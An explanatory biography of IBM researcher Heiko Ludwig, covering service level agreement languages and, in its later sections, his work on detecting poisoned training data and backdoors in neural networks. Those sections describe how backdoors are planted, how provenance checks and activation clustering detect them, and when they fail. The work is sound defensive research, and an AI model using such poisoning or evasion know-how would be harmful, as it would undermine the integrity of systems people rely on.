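# Heiko Ludwig: a career at IBM Research from service level agreements to AI security

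## Who is Heiko Ludwig, and what posts has he held at IBM?

Heiko Ludwig is an information systems researcher at IBM Research. He trained in Germany, joined IBM around the late 1990s, and has worked for it in Zurich, New York State, South America and California. Readers are most likely to know him from work on web services, which are programs that other programs call over a network, or on the security of machine learning. He co-authored Web Service Level Agreement (WSLA), a widely cited language for service contracts that software can read and check. He also co-authored an early defence against backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

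A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract clause or document that states how well a service must perform, how the parties measure this and what happens after a breach. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Federated learning trains one model across several data holders without collecting their data in one place.

### Bamberg

Ludwig earned a Diplom, a German degree at the level of a master's, in 1992 and a doctorate in 1997, both at Otto-Friedrich University in Bamberg, Germany. IBM Research's profile of him, *Heiko Ludwig*, lists the subject of his degrees as information systems, or Wirtschaftsinformatik. A biographical note in *The WSLA Framework* by Keller and Ludwig (2002) lists it as "computer science and business administration". The two descriptions are consistent because Wirtschaftsinformatik, a separate discipline at German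 universities, combines those two subjects.

CSAuthors' *Heiko Ludwig*, an online bibliography, gives the title of his thesis as *Koordination objektzentrierter Kooperationen: Metamodell und Konzept eines Basisdienstes für verteilte Arbeitsgruppen*, roughly "Coordination of object-centred cooperation: metamodel and concept of a basic service for distributed work groups". A distributed work group is a set of people who work together from different places. Their cooperation is object-centred if it is organised around something they share, such as a document that several of them edit. Someone or something must then coordinate who does what to the document, and in what order.

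Judging by the title, Ludwig approached this problem with both a metamodel and a basic service. A metamodel provides the vocabulary and rules for describing a whole class of cases, here the many forms that such cooperation can take. A basic service is shared infrastructure that handles coordination for the group's various applications, so that each doesn't have to do it separately. His earliest paper in the bibliography, from 1996, is on a related topic. It concerns integrating applications for computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies software for groups, to help people cooperate at a distance.

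### Zurich

By February 1999 Ludwig was at IBM's Zurich Research Laboratory in Rüschlikon, just outside the city. He and his colleague Yigal Hoffner gave that address on a paper for a workshop in San Francisco, published in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Vol-17* (1999). The paper was about CrossFlow, a European research project on business processes that run across several companies.

The year he joined is less certain, but the safest estimate is between 1997 and the beginning of 1999. *CrossFlow* (1999) briefly outlines the project, which began in September 1998 with IBM as prime contractor and was planned to run for two years. Ludwig may have been there at the start or arrived a few months later. His only 1998 paper in the bibliography is about services in electronic commerce rather than work groups, which would fit a move to IBM soon after the doctorate, though researchers also change subject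 without changing employer.

He was in Zurich for at least two years. *CrossFlow* (Hoffner, Ludwig and colleagues, 2001), a later paper on combining the project's workflow software with electronic markets, still lists the Zurich laboratory as his address. Months can pass between writing and publication, though, and he had left Zurich by the middle of that year.

### New York

Ludwig became a visiting scientist at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, in June 2001, according to Keller and Ludwig's biographical note. He belonged to the department for Distributed Systems and Services and worked on electronic contracts, including how to represent them in a form that machines can process and how to design systems that act on them.

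Ludwig worked on WSLA at Watson during these years, though his present profile places him at the Almaden Research Center in California. IBM issued his and Alexander Keller's account of the WSLA framework as a research report on 22 May 2002, and both men gave Watson addresses. Keller was a research staff member there with a doctorate from Munich. The language specification, dated July 2002, has five authors: Ludwig, Keller, Asit Dan, Richard Franck and Richard P. King.

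Ludwig usually published with co-authors. Two of the exceptions date from his time at Watson. The first is *A Conceptual Framework for Electronic Contract Automation*, a report IBM issued in October 2002. The second is *Web Services QoS*, the text of a keynote speech on quality of service (QoS), which the CSAuthors bibliography lists under 2003. In it he argued that methods for describing and advertising quality already existed, and that the main open problem was to implement a service that lived up to its description. He still gave Watson as his address, so what began as a visit had lasted at least two years or so.

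### South America and California

His movements after that are harder to date, because IBM Research gives no years for his earlier positions at Watson, at Zurich and at the company's "South American Delivery Centers in Argentina and Brazil". Delivery centres are operational sites where staff run computer systems and support services for client companies, so the posts there are the only ones in his listed IBM career outside the research laboratories.

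The order of the list in his profile doesn't establish when he was in South America. If it runs backwards in time, as such lists often do, Watson and Zurich are in the right order and South America came before both, in the short stretch between his doctorate and February 1999. Or the profile may simply list the two laboratories first and the delivery centres after them. The second reading seems likelier, since many of his papers from about 2007 to 2012 address problems of a company that runs services for others: how to handle requests from a service catalogue, dispatch work in global service delivery, and manage a process that varies from case to case. The bibliography lists only one paper each for 2011 and 2012, his fewest in any year between 2000 and 2020, which a period in operations could explain. But this evidence doesn't establish a date, because a researcher in New York or California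 could have written all of those papers.

The move to Almaden, in San Jose, is only a little clearer. Patent Leaderboard's *Heiko H. Ludwig*, a machine-made listing, gives weak early evidence that he was in California. It places him in San Francisco based on two patents issued in January and October 2018. Patents usually take more than a year to issue, so he could well have been in the state before 2018, and an inventor's listed location does not identify a laboratory. One of his co-inventors on both patents was Nathalie Baracaldo, an Almaden researcher and later his main collaborator on poisoned data, which gives some support for placing him at Almaden.

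Firm evidence that Ludwig worked at Almaden comes from the author note for *Federated Learning*, the 2022 book he edited with Baracaldo. The note, which the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln reproduces, lists both of them there. Ludwig therefore moved from Watson to Almaden between 2003 and 2022, probably before 2018, and may have held the South American posts in the same period.

### What he manages

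Ludwig is a Principal Research Staff Member and Senior Manager at IBM. The first title is a senior rank for IBM's scientists, and the second is a post with responsibility for other people's work. The unit name that follows these titles has changed in recent years.

The 2022 author note lists the unit as AI Platforms. According to Akademibokhandeln, Ludwig coordinated the federated learning programme at IBM Research and oversaw research on distributed AI, meaning AI systems whose data or computation is spread across many places. He is the first of 24 authors listed in dblp for the 2020 white paper that introduced IBM's federated learning framework, but according to the 2022 author note, Baracaldo led the team that designed the framework.

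By November 2025 the unit was called Granite Data Platforms, after Granite, IBM's family of language models. The title appears in the November 2025 and February 2026 copies of IBM Research's staff list, *People*. It was also on his own profile in April 2026, the latest date for which his position can be confirmed.

The heading of that profile gives the Granite title, but the biography below it still describes him as leading the AI Platforms research group. He might hold both jobs, or the group might have a new name, but the simplest explanation is that someone updated the heading and not the biography. Alongside federated learning, privacy and security, the biography lists data acquisition and "the relationship between data and model performance" among his current topics, which would suit a manager of data for language models. His recent publications also fit that job. They include a 2024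 paper on Granite models for computer code and a 2025 study of how the quality of training data affects language models. It is therefore reasonable to treat Granite Data Platforms as his present post and AI Platforms as the earlier one, with the change at some point between 2022 and November 2025.

### Honours, editing and publication counts

Ludwig's best-known honour outside IBM is the title of Distinguished Engineer from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists. He held the title, a form of ACM's distinguished membership, by 2022, but the year he received it is unclear. Candidates need at least 15 years of professional experience and five years of professional membership within the last ten (ACM, 2023). They must also have achieved something significant in computing or had a significant impact on it, and ACM expects them to have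 mentored younger colleagues.

IBM has also named him a Master Inventor, a title for employees with a strong record of patents. He had two patents in 2018 and five in 2022. The five put him in the top 7 per cent of IBM's inventors for that year, according to the 2022 page of Patent Leaderboard's *Heiko H. Ludwig*, though the ranking counts patents without considering their importance. At least two of the five are about detecting backdoors or poisoned data.

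His main editorial post was at the *International Journal of Cooperative Information Systems*, which covers much the same subject as his early work, information systems that have to work together across organisations. He published there in 2003, co-wrote a guest editors' introduction in 2013, and published there again in 2017 before becoming one of its chief editors. The dates of his term are approximate. Ley's (2010) index of the journal's volumes, *International Journal of Cooperative Information Systems (IJCIS)*, lists Mike Papazoglou and Gunter Schlageter as editors-in-chief in March 2010. The 2022 author note lists Ludwig as co-editor in chief, and he had stepped down by April 2026, when he was editor-in-chief emeritus. He remained an associate editor of two journals.

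How much he has published depends on who is counting:

| Source | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Akademibokhandeln (author note) | 2022 | more than 150 publications, with more than 8,000 citations |
| CSAuthors | papers from 1996 to 2025 | at least 118 papers |
| IBM Research (profile) | April 2026 | more than 100 refereed works of various kinds, plus technical reports |

The oldest of these figures is the highest, so the three cannot all be correct counts of the same thing. The author note presumably includes kinds of work that the others leave out, perhaps technical reports. The CSAuthors figure includes his doctoral thesis and counts versions of a paper separately. *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* appears in the CSAuthors list three times, as a preprint, a workshop paper and an extended abstract. "More than 100" is the cautious figure for refereed work, and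 most of those papers have several co-authors.

According to IBM Research, Ludwig has also chaired conferences, served on doctoral and tenure committees at universities, and reviewed projects for the European Union's research programme on information technology. He represented IBM in a working group of the Open Grid Forum, a standards body for computing across many sites. The group published WS-Agreement, a standard for agreements between the providers and users of web services.

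## What did his work on service level agreements do?

Around 2000, companies were starting to buy services from one another over the internet, from web hosting and rented applications to feeds of financial information. New standards let a program find a supplier's service and connect to it on demand, so a business relationship could begin and end quickly. Handling the contracts was much slower, because SLAs were written in ordinary prose and staff had to set up systems to match them and check by hand whether the supplier kept its promises. Keller and Ludwig (2002) set out to automate this work in *Defining and Monitoring Service Level Agreements for Dynamic e-Business*.

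### CrossFlow

Ludwig had already worked on machine-readable contracts in Zurich, as part of the CrossFlow project. He described the system in 2000 with Paul Grefen of the University of Twente, Karl Aberer of the German institute GMD-IPSI, and Yigal Hoffner. A supplier advertised a contract template through a matchmaking service. When a customer's process reached a task to be outsourced, the customer's software sent the matchmaker its requirements, such as a maximum price, and chose among the offers it received. Software on both sides then used the finished contract to link the two companies' systems, and removed the link when the work was over.

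A CrossFlow contract also described the steps of the work, so the customer could follow its progress and, where the contract allowed, stop it, undo part of it or change its details. One planned application was the delivery of mobile phones by TNT for KPN Telecom, whose customers wanted to track their orders. The other was car damage claims at the Irish insurer Church & General, which relied on outside garages and assessors. The article appeared before either trial, so the benefits it describes are predictions.

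### What "availability" meant

WSLA covered one part of such contracts, the promised quality of the service, and went into much more detail about how to measure it. Keller and Ludwig included this detail because of a study of nearly three dozen SLAs then in use for rented applications, web hosting and outsourced computing. They found that the same term could mean very different things. Some suppliers counted an application as available if a user could open a network connection to the server, even if the application itself was not working. Others required that the customer could reach the application, or that the server answered a particular monitoring program. Others used elaborate formulas. Many contracts also made exceptions for maintenance, weekends or failures that had done the customer no material harm.

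Keller and Ludwig showed that the definitions varied but did not report how common each one was. This variation was enough to rule out a language with a single built-in definition of availability. But the contracts shared a structure, since each named the parties, the quantities promised, the measurements behind them, the method of calculation, the required levels, and the consequences of missing those levels. A common language could therefore fix that structure and leave the definitions to the parties.

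### How a WSLA document works

The WSLA language distinguishes four levels of measurement:

- **Resource metrics** are raw readings from the supplier's equipment and programs, such as a count of requests.
- **Composite metrics** are calculations from those readings, such as an average over an hour.
- **SLA parameters** are metrics that apply to a particular customer and have a permitted range.
- **Business metrics** translate the parameters into money, for example what an outage costs the customer.

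Keller and Ludwig explained in their research report of May 2002 that the supplier mainly defines the raw readings, and the customer has more say at each later level. For instance, a customer needs to know the availability of the machines that run its own applications, and has little use for the average across a whole data centre. It might also ask for a reading every 30 seconds, or a daily log of who had entered the machine room. Very frequent measurement can slow a shared machine and cause the supplier to break its promises to other customers. Business metrics normally stay private, and WSLA concentrated on the other three levels.

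The document has three parts. The first lists the parties, the second describes the service and how to measure it, and the third contains the obligations, which are either service level objectives or action guarantees. A service level objective is a promise that the service will be in a certain state, such as responding within two seconds during office hours. An action guarantee is a promise to do something in a given situation, such as notify the customer of a breach.

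### From a probe to a breach notice

*Web Service Level Agreement (WSLA) Language Specification* (Ludwig, Keller and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the language with a fictional stock-quote service. ACMEProvider supplies the quotes and XInc buys them. ACMEProvider hires an outside company, YMeasurement, to measure availability. ACMEProvider and XInc both hire ZAuditing to judge whether ACMEProvider has kept its promises.

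The 2002 conference paper gives the values for a version of this agreement. YMeasurement sends a request to a web address once a minute to find out whether the operation that returns a stock quote is available. It records a 0 for each failure. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the formula for the SLA parameter UpTimeRatio is:

UpTimeRatio = 1 − (number of zeros ÷ 1,440)

If 145 probes fail in a day, the ratio is about 0.899, just under the agreement's threshold of 0.9. The service level objective, which runs for a month from 30 November 2001, requires throughput greater than 1,000 transactions a minute only when UpTimeRatio is less than 0.9. ZAuditing tests this condition whenever a new value arrives. With 145 failed probes, ACMEProvider is in breach if throughput is 950 but not if it is 1,050. If only 100 probes fail, it is not in breach, however low the throughput.

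An action guarantee obliges ZAuditing to notify XInc of any breach. The notice names the guarantee that triggered it and the two parameters involved, UpTimeRatio and throughput. In this example ZAuditing must send a notice every time the test fails, but the parties could have chosen to require one only when a breach begins, or both when it begins and when it ends.

The example also shows that a formal clause can be more precise than a description in prose. Keller and Ludwig described the objective in words as a throughput above 1,000 "even if" availability falls below 90 per cent, which a reader could take as a promise about throughput at all times. The formal version applies only when availability is low, and a program would enforce it that way.

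### Why outsiders measure and judge

A supplier that measures its own service has an interest in the result. WSLA therefore lets the customer and supplier, who sign the agreement, give the measuring or judging to "supporting parties". They might do so because neither wants the job or one doesn't trust the other to do it properly. They can also have several companies measure the same thing and compare the results. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the supporting parties do not sign the agreement and are not liable under it, though they may have separate contracts with whoever hired them.

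Each outsider receives only the part of the agreement that it needs. YMeasurement needs to know what to measure and where to send the values, but not what ACMEProvider has promised. ZAuditing needs the promises and the measured values to check them against. Limiting what each company sees protects the customer's confidential terms. It also helps a supplier, which may want to hide which parts of its business it has outsourced and to whom.

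Independence still depends on how the parties fill in the document. In the 2002 example, YMeasurement calculates the uptime figure, but under the agreement ACMEProvider, the company being judged, passes it to ZAuditing. The 2003 specification describes a safer arrangement, in which ZAuditing reads the availability figures directly from YMeasurement.

### The life of an agreement, and what IBM built

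Keller and Ludwig divided the life of an agreement into five phases:

1. **Negotiation and establishment.** The customer and supplier choose the measurements, agree the terms and sign, with the help of an authoring tool.
2. **Deployment.** Software checks that the document is valid and sends each organisation its part.
3. **Measurement and reporting.** One service collects and calculates the values, and another compares them with the promised levels.
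4. **Corrective action.** After a breach, a management service looks up the agreed remedy and asks the supplier's business side for permission to apply it.
5. **Termination.** The agreement expires or a party ends it under the agreed conditions.

IBM built the services for deployment, measurement and evaluating conditions, and released them together as the SLA Compliance Monitor, part of its Web Services Toolkit. The monitor still did not cover the whole language in January 2003, when the specification marked several functions as unsupported, including the mean and the median. An author who wanted an average would have had to build it from simpler functions.

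Automatic correction remained an open problem. In 2002 it was limited to opening a trouble ticket or alerting the supplier's management system. Doing more would have required a supplier to reveal what its management software could do, and some remedies, such as installing new servers, need people. Customers also share machines, so fixing one customer's service can breach another's agreement. A supplier might decide that it was cheaper to pay a penalty to a small customer than to let down a large one. Keller and Ludwig treated this as a matter of business policy for a person to decide, and postponed the component that was to represent that policy. By 2004, however, IBM researchers had used WSLA to drive the automatic allocation of computing resources.

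### Criticism

WSLA drew an objection from the makers of SLAng, a rival language developed at University College London (UCL). In *Precise Service Level Agreements* (2004), Skene, Lamanna and Emmerich argued that WSLA did not constrain how the monitoring programs worked. Two parties could agree on a formula and still disagree about what the numbers in it represented.

SLAng defines its terms using a formal model of how clients and services behave. For reliability, each failed or late request counts as downtime equal to the shortest gap the contract allows between requests. If the client may send ten requests a second, each failure counts as a tenth of a second of downtime.

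The objection applies to the stock-quote example. The agreement gives the address that YMeasurement probes, but the clause does not specify what the program at that address must check before it reports the service as available. That allows the same ambiguity that Keller and Ludwig had found in prose contracts. Skene and colleagues also noted that WSLA had no formal definition for its expressions over metrics. This affects the example too, because it declares the result of the division by 1,440 to be a whole number. A program that dropped the fraction, as whole-number division usually does, would report perfect availability unless every probe that day had failed.

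WSLA partly addresses this by letting the parties appoint a monitor they both trust. SLAng's stricter approach had its own drawbacks. UCL's *The SLAng SLA Language*, a guide to the project, advised against using it for real contracts until it had been validated further. SLAng also required that both sides be able to observe whatever the contract measured, directly or through someone they trusted. For internet services, this meant including the network companies between them in a chain of agreements, which the project expected to hold back adoption. Skene and colleagues themselves praised WSLA for keeping monitoring clauses separate from the rest of the contract, and listed this among the features SLAng could borrow.

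An assessment from the University of Edinburgh was more favourable. In *Specification and Satisfaction of SLAs in Service Oriented Architectures*, Anderson, Grau and Hughes (2005) judged WSLA one of the most suitable languages for their requirements because it was precise and easy to extend. But they found no dedicated construct for penalties, no way to rank one promise above another and no explicit treatment of exceptions. The last gap matters most because many of the commercial contracts in IBM's own study had exceptions.

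### WS-Agreement and Cremona

Ludwig (2006) also wrote, in *WS-Agreement Concepts and Use*, that WSLA offered no mechanism for establishing an agreement, and that connecting an agreement to the systems that had to fulfil it took substantial extra work. His example was a clearing house that settles trades for brokers. A broker might need much more capacity after market news, but had to telephone for it, and an agent then checked whether the clearing house could supply it. Ludwig wanted the broker's software to be able to buy the capacity itself from whichever clearing house made the best offer. The clearing house had to be able to refuse, because each new agreement uses machines that it needs to fulfil its existing agreements.

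WS-Agreement, the standard on which Ludwig represented IBM, was meant for such cases. He and Asit Dan, who also co-wrote WSLA, were two of the nine people who wrote the June 2004 draft in a working group of the Global Grid Forum, the forerunner of the Open Grid Forum. *Cremona* (Ludwig, Dan and Kearney, 2004) explains that the supplier typically publishes a template with blanks, much like a pre-printed contract for the sale of a car. The customer's software fills in the blanks and submits it, and the supplier accepts or rejects it. Once an agreement is in force, either side's software can check whether a guarantee is fulfilled, violated or not yet determined.

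The WS-Agreement standard left out much of what WSLA had covered. It had no vocabulary for writing service level objectives, so the parties had to use another language. It also had no procedure for negotiating beyond an offer and a reply. It therefore complemented WSLA more than it replaced it, although Anderson and colleagues reported that it was also adopting and extending many of WSLA's concepts.

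Cremona, short for "Creation and Monitoring of Agreements", was IBM's design for the software that each side would need, together with a library of Java code. When an offer arrives, Cremona passes it to a decision-making component, which checks whether the supplier has the capacity. If it does, Cremona creates a record of the agreement and signals the supplier's systems to prepare. The library contained the parts that are the same for every service. Users had to write the parts that depended on their own systems, including the capacity check and the monitoring. Much of the work that Ludwig had complained of in WSLA therefore remained. Ludwig and colleagues assumed that companies using Cremona already had a business relationship with each other, so the design did not cover trust or pricing.

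### Adoption and later languages

Most of the evidence that the work was used comes from software tools and research. IBM distributed the WSLA monitor in its toolkit, and its public server holds the specification in a folder for WebSphere Commerce 5.5, a product for online shops. Other developers built WSAG4J, a software framework for creating and monitoring agreements, on WS-Agreement. *A WS-Agreement Based SLA Implementation for the CMAC Platform* (Galati, Djemame and colleagues, 2014) applied the standard to a platform that involved the universities of Leeds and York and the company Cybula. Liegener's *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* (2012), an entry in a European research network's glossary, used both WSLA and WS-Agreement to define the term. These examples show that other researchers and developers took up the work, but not that companies wrote commercial contracts in either language.

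Ludwig returned to service level agreements when cloud computing made rented services common. With colleagues, he introduced rSLA in 2015 and ysla in 2018. The first was a language and monitoring system for services that change quickly, and the second was for managing large numbers of agreements with reusable, configurable terms.

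## How did he come to work on poisoned training data, and how well did the defences work?

Ludwig came to AI security through work on networked sensors. In the workshop paper *Data Provenance Model for Internet of Things (IoT) Systems* (Olufowobi, Engel and colleagues, 2016), he and five co-authors proposed a way to record where sensor data comes from. Their example was a home with sensors that monitor an elderly person's health. If the system reports a heart attack, relatives and doctors need to know which readings led to the alarm, and whether a sensor was faulty or someone had tampered with it. The problem resembles SLA monitoring, where a customer has to rely on measurements from other people's machines.

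Provenance is the record of where a data point came from and what has happened to it since. In the model that Olufowobi and colleagues proposed, each record contains an identifier for the data point, the records of any data that went into it, and its context, such as the device and the time. They illustrated this with a sensor that reads 77, 55 and 63°F at 5, 6 and 7 a.m. One program averages the readings to 65°F, and another converts the average to 17.78°C. The record for the final value leads back through both programs to the three original readings. It would also help someone trace a mistake, such as the one in this example's conversion step, where 65°F should have become 18.33°C.

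The model did not itself stop anyone from forging a record, so Ludwig and colleagues proposed in a companion paper to protect the records with a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to reveal any change to past entries.

The 2016 paper gives Ludwig's address as Almaden, so he had moved to California by then.

### From sensor records to poisoned data

Nathalie Baracaldo, one of the co-authors, finished her doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh that year and became first author of the group's next papers on the subject. An undated University of Pittsburgh profile, *Meet Nathalie Baracaldo, Ph.D. in IS*, lists her as leader of IBM's AI Security and Privacy Solutions team at Almaden and primary investigator for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

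Until then, investigators had mainly used provenance, the record of where data came from, to work out what had gone wrong after an attack. In November 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used it in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* to find poisoned data before a model goes into service. They considered an attacker who wants to make the model inaccurate and controls some but not all of the data sources. The attacker can change the data but not its provenance. For instance, a fraudster might report false credit card transactions to mislead a fraud detector, but can't change which account they appear under.

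The method has four steps:

1. Group the untrusted data by source, such as the device that sent it.
2. Train one model on all the groups, and another on all but the group under test.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on trusted data.
4. Drop the group if the model trained without it is more accurate, then move on to the next group.

An earlier defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests data points one at a time. A single point often has too little effect to notice, but a group of points from a compromised device can have a clear effect. Grouping also reduces retraining. With 12 devices that each send 100 points, the 2017 method retrains the model about 12 times, while RONI retrains it at least 1,200 times.

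### Working without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues designed a second version for cases where nobody can check any of the data by hand. It splits each source's data at random between a training set and a test set, but this means the test set may contain poisoned data too.

They showed why this matters with a small simulation. A model learns that points above zero usually belong to class 1 and points below zero to class 0. A compromised source adds points at 1 and 10, all labelled as class 0. This pushes the model's dividing line up to 2.84, and the model scores 82 per cent on the test data. Removing the source's points from the training set moves the line to −0.20, close to where it should be, but accuracy appears to fall to 78 per cent. This happens because the poisoned test points at 1 still carry the wrong label, so the better model is marked wrong for putting them in class 1.

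A defender who looked only at those scores would keep the poisoned data. If the defender also removes the suspect source's points from the test data, the better model scores 93 per cent and the defender can identify the source as compromised. Provenance makes this possible by linking the source's points in the training set to those in the test set.

### How well the provenance defence worked

The 2017 experiments tested only the version with trusted data, in a simulation of networked devices. In one experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied training points for a model that sorts data into two classes. Without a defence, the poisoned points reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent. The provenance defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on legitimate data alone. It also did better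 than RONI in a test on handwritten 4s and 0s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images.

Baracaldo and colleagues then varied the number of points per device and the share of compromised devices. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would achieve about 50.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance defence | RONI (calibrated) |
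|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 50 | 40% | 50.0 | 73.8 | 50.0 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 |

With 50 points per device and 10 per cent of devices compromised, the defence did worse than no defence, at 83.4 against 85.8 per cent. The likely cause is false alarms, which Baracaldo and colleagues warned could be very damaging. Dropping an honest device discards all its data, which can do more harm than the poisoned data when the attack is mild. The defence was much more useful against heavier attacks, but a user rarely knows in advance how heavy an attack will be.

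The simulation also made the method's task easier, because compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent none. Grouping by device therefore separated the two perfectly. A device that sent a mixture would probably be harder to judge.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up paper, addressed some of these problems by adding a calibration step. This step measures how much accuracy normally changes when a legitimate group is removed from the training data. The method then drops a group only if doing so improves accuracy by unusually more than that. IBM's project description, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists a best paper award for this work at an IEEE conference in July 2018.

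Its main example was a regulator that trains a model on readings from sensors around factories. A polluting factory that could not forge its sensors' records could still influence the air near them. Provenance shows which sensor produced a reading but not whether the reading is representative, so the regulator would still need to test each sensor's effect on the model.

The follow-up also considered compromised devices that cover for each other when there is no trusted data. In one simulation, removing a compromised device lowered accuracy from 89 to 78 per cent because of data points a second compromised device had supplied. The proposed remedy was to recheck the devices already cleared whenever the method finds a bad one. This takes much more computation, since the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of devices.

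With trusted data, the calibrated method still improved accuracy when 70 per cent of the devices were compromised, but without it, the method stopped helping once poison reached 25 per cent. The experiment doesn't support the paper's claim elsewhere that the method is still useful at 25 per cent.

### Activation clustering

These methods look for data that makes a model less accurate. They are poorly suited to backdoors, which stay hidden on ordinary test data, so removing the poison would not improve the model's score. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) ruled out the 2017 method for this reason in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They also considered it impractical to retrain a large neural network so many times.

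Bryant Chen, who had worked on both provenance papers, was the first author. Ludwig and Baracaldo were among his seven co-authors. The workshop version lists the team's addresses as Almaden, IBM's Yorktown laboratory and the University of Michigan.

Their method relies on a network giving two images the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker takes pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them, labels them as speed limits and adds them to the training data. The network learns to recognise real speed limit signs by their usual features, but the poisoned images by the features of a stop sign together with the note. This difference appears in the activations, the intermediate values the network computes before its output.

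Activation clustering works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run each training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by label, and compress the activations of each example to ten numbers.
4. Split the examples under each label into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups similar items.
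5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even when all the data is clean. Chen and colleagues found exclusionary reclassification to be the most reliable test. They trained a new network without the suspect cluster, then used it to classify the cluster. The score is the number of examples that receive their original label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. Suppose a cluster contains 100 images labelled as speed limits, and the new network classifies 5 as speed limits and 90 as stop signs. The score is 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.06. By default, a cluster with a score below 1 counts as poisoned.

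A faster test compares the sizes of the clusters, since poisoned data tends to form a small cluster while clean data often splits more evenly. But two clean classes in the experiments split 70 to 30, so a small cluster is weaker evidence of poisoning. A person can also inspect the clusters, for instance by looking at the average image in each one.

### Results on digits, signs and reviews

With 10 per cent of the MNIST data poisoned, activation clustering identified examples as poisoned or legitimate with 99.97 per cent accuracy, so it missed almost no poisoned examples and raised almost no false alarms. Clustering the raw images was 58.6 per cent accurate, but this is a weak benchmark, because labelling all the data clean would have been 90 per cent accurate. Raw clustering also did much better when a third of the data was poisoned, reaching 90.8 per cent.

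For traffic signs, Chen and colleagues used images taken from a moving car, sorted into five classes. The method was 100 per cent accurate at detecting the stop signs with sticky notes, whether 15 or 33 per cent of the class was poisoned. They could not test it at 10 per cent because the backdoor did not work at that level.

In the test on film reviews, they added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The paper reports 100 per cent accuracy here too, but IBM's project description gives 97 per cent, perhaps from an earlier run. Chen and colleagues called the work on text an initial exploration. They also tested classes containing several kinds of image, such as 7s, 8s and 9s under one label, and poison from several sources. Accuracy in these tests stayed at 99.9 per cent or above.

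The method can also help repair a model. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on those alone, which took 14 epochs, or passes through the data. Retraining from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. In a model whose training data was one-third poisoned, the repair reduced the error rate, which had been 31 to 36 per cent for each digit, to less than 2 per cent.

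### Release and patents

IBM added activation clustering to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, its open-source library for defending AI models. It had launched the library in April 2018, mainly to protect finished models from misleading inputs. IBM Research announced the addition in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, at the time of Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Ludwig co-wrote the accompanying white paper, but the announcement does not quote him. Its views on AI security, like those in his joint papers, are not necessarily his own.

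IBM also received a patent on activation clustering in November 2021, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), with Ludwig among the seven inventors. He is also an inventor on two related patent applications. *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020) covers the provenance defence, and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification* (Baracaldo Angel, Chen and Ludwig, 2021) covers the test for poisoned clusters.

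### Later verdicts

The near-perfect scores came from tests on small, simple datasets, against attackers who made no attempt to avoid this defence. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around it "at a first glance" but asked for further work. IBM Research was more cautious in its announcement, warning that attackers who know about a defence can often bypass it and naming this as a key problem to work on next.

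Later research supports that caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of them. Researchers had tested over 73 per cent of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Results on such datasets did not reliably carry over to harder ones. This finding concerns the field as a whole, but the original evidence for activation clustering has the same weakness.

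The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that inspect activations as powerful when their assumptions hold, including that poisoned examples form a recognisable group and that the defender has full access to the model. These methods are less dependable otherwise.

The most direct recent test is by Suresh Tamang, a graduate researcher at the University of the Cumberlands. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) applied activation clustering to chest X-rays and to CIFAR-10, with five runs at each level of poisoning. On the X-rays, the method found an average of at least 99.5 per cent of the poisoned images at every level. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6 per cent when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned and 96 per cent when 5 per cent was. When 10 per cent was poisoned,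 it found none in any run, although the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time. It also wrongly flagged at least 3 per cent of the images in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data.

Tamang's probable but unconfirmed explanation for the complete failure is a size limit in the software. The software flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35 per cent of its class, and in those runs half of the affected class was poisoned. Tamang did not use exclusionary reclassification, the test that Chen and colleagues had recommended over cluster size. The failure is therefore evidence against the faster version of the method, but it is unknown whether the full version would have caught the poison. Either way, finding no poison does not show that a dataset is clean.

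Training data for language models is also difficult to screen. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once developers add similar clean data, so checking one batch in isolation may miss the danger.

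## What did he do in federated learning, and then on data for language models?

Ludwig's work on poisoned data assumed that someone could gather the training data in one place and examine it, which companies often can't do. At IBM Research, he coordinated work on federated learning, which lets companies train a shared model without pooling their data. *IBM Federated Learning* (Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2020), the white paper on IBM's system, explains why companies wanted the technique.

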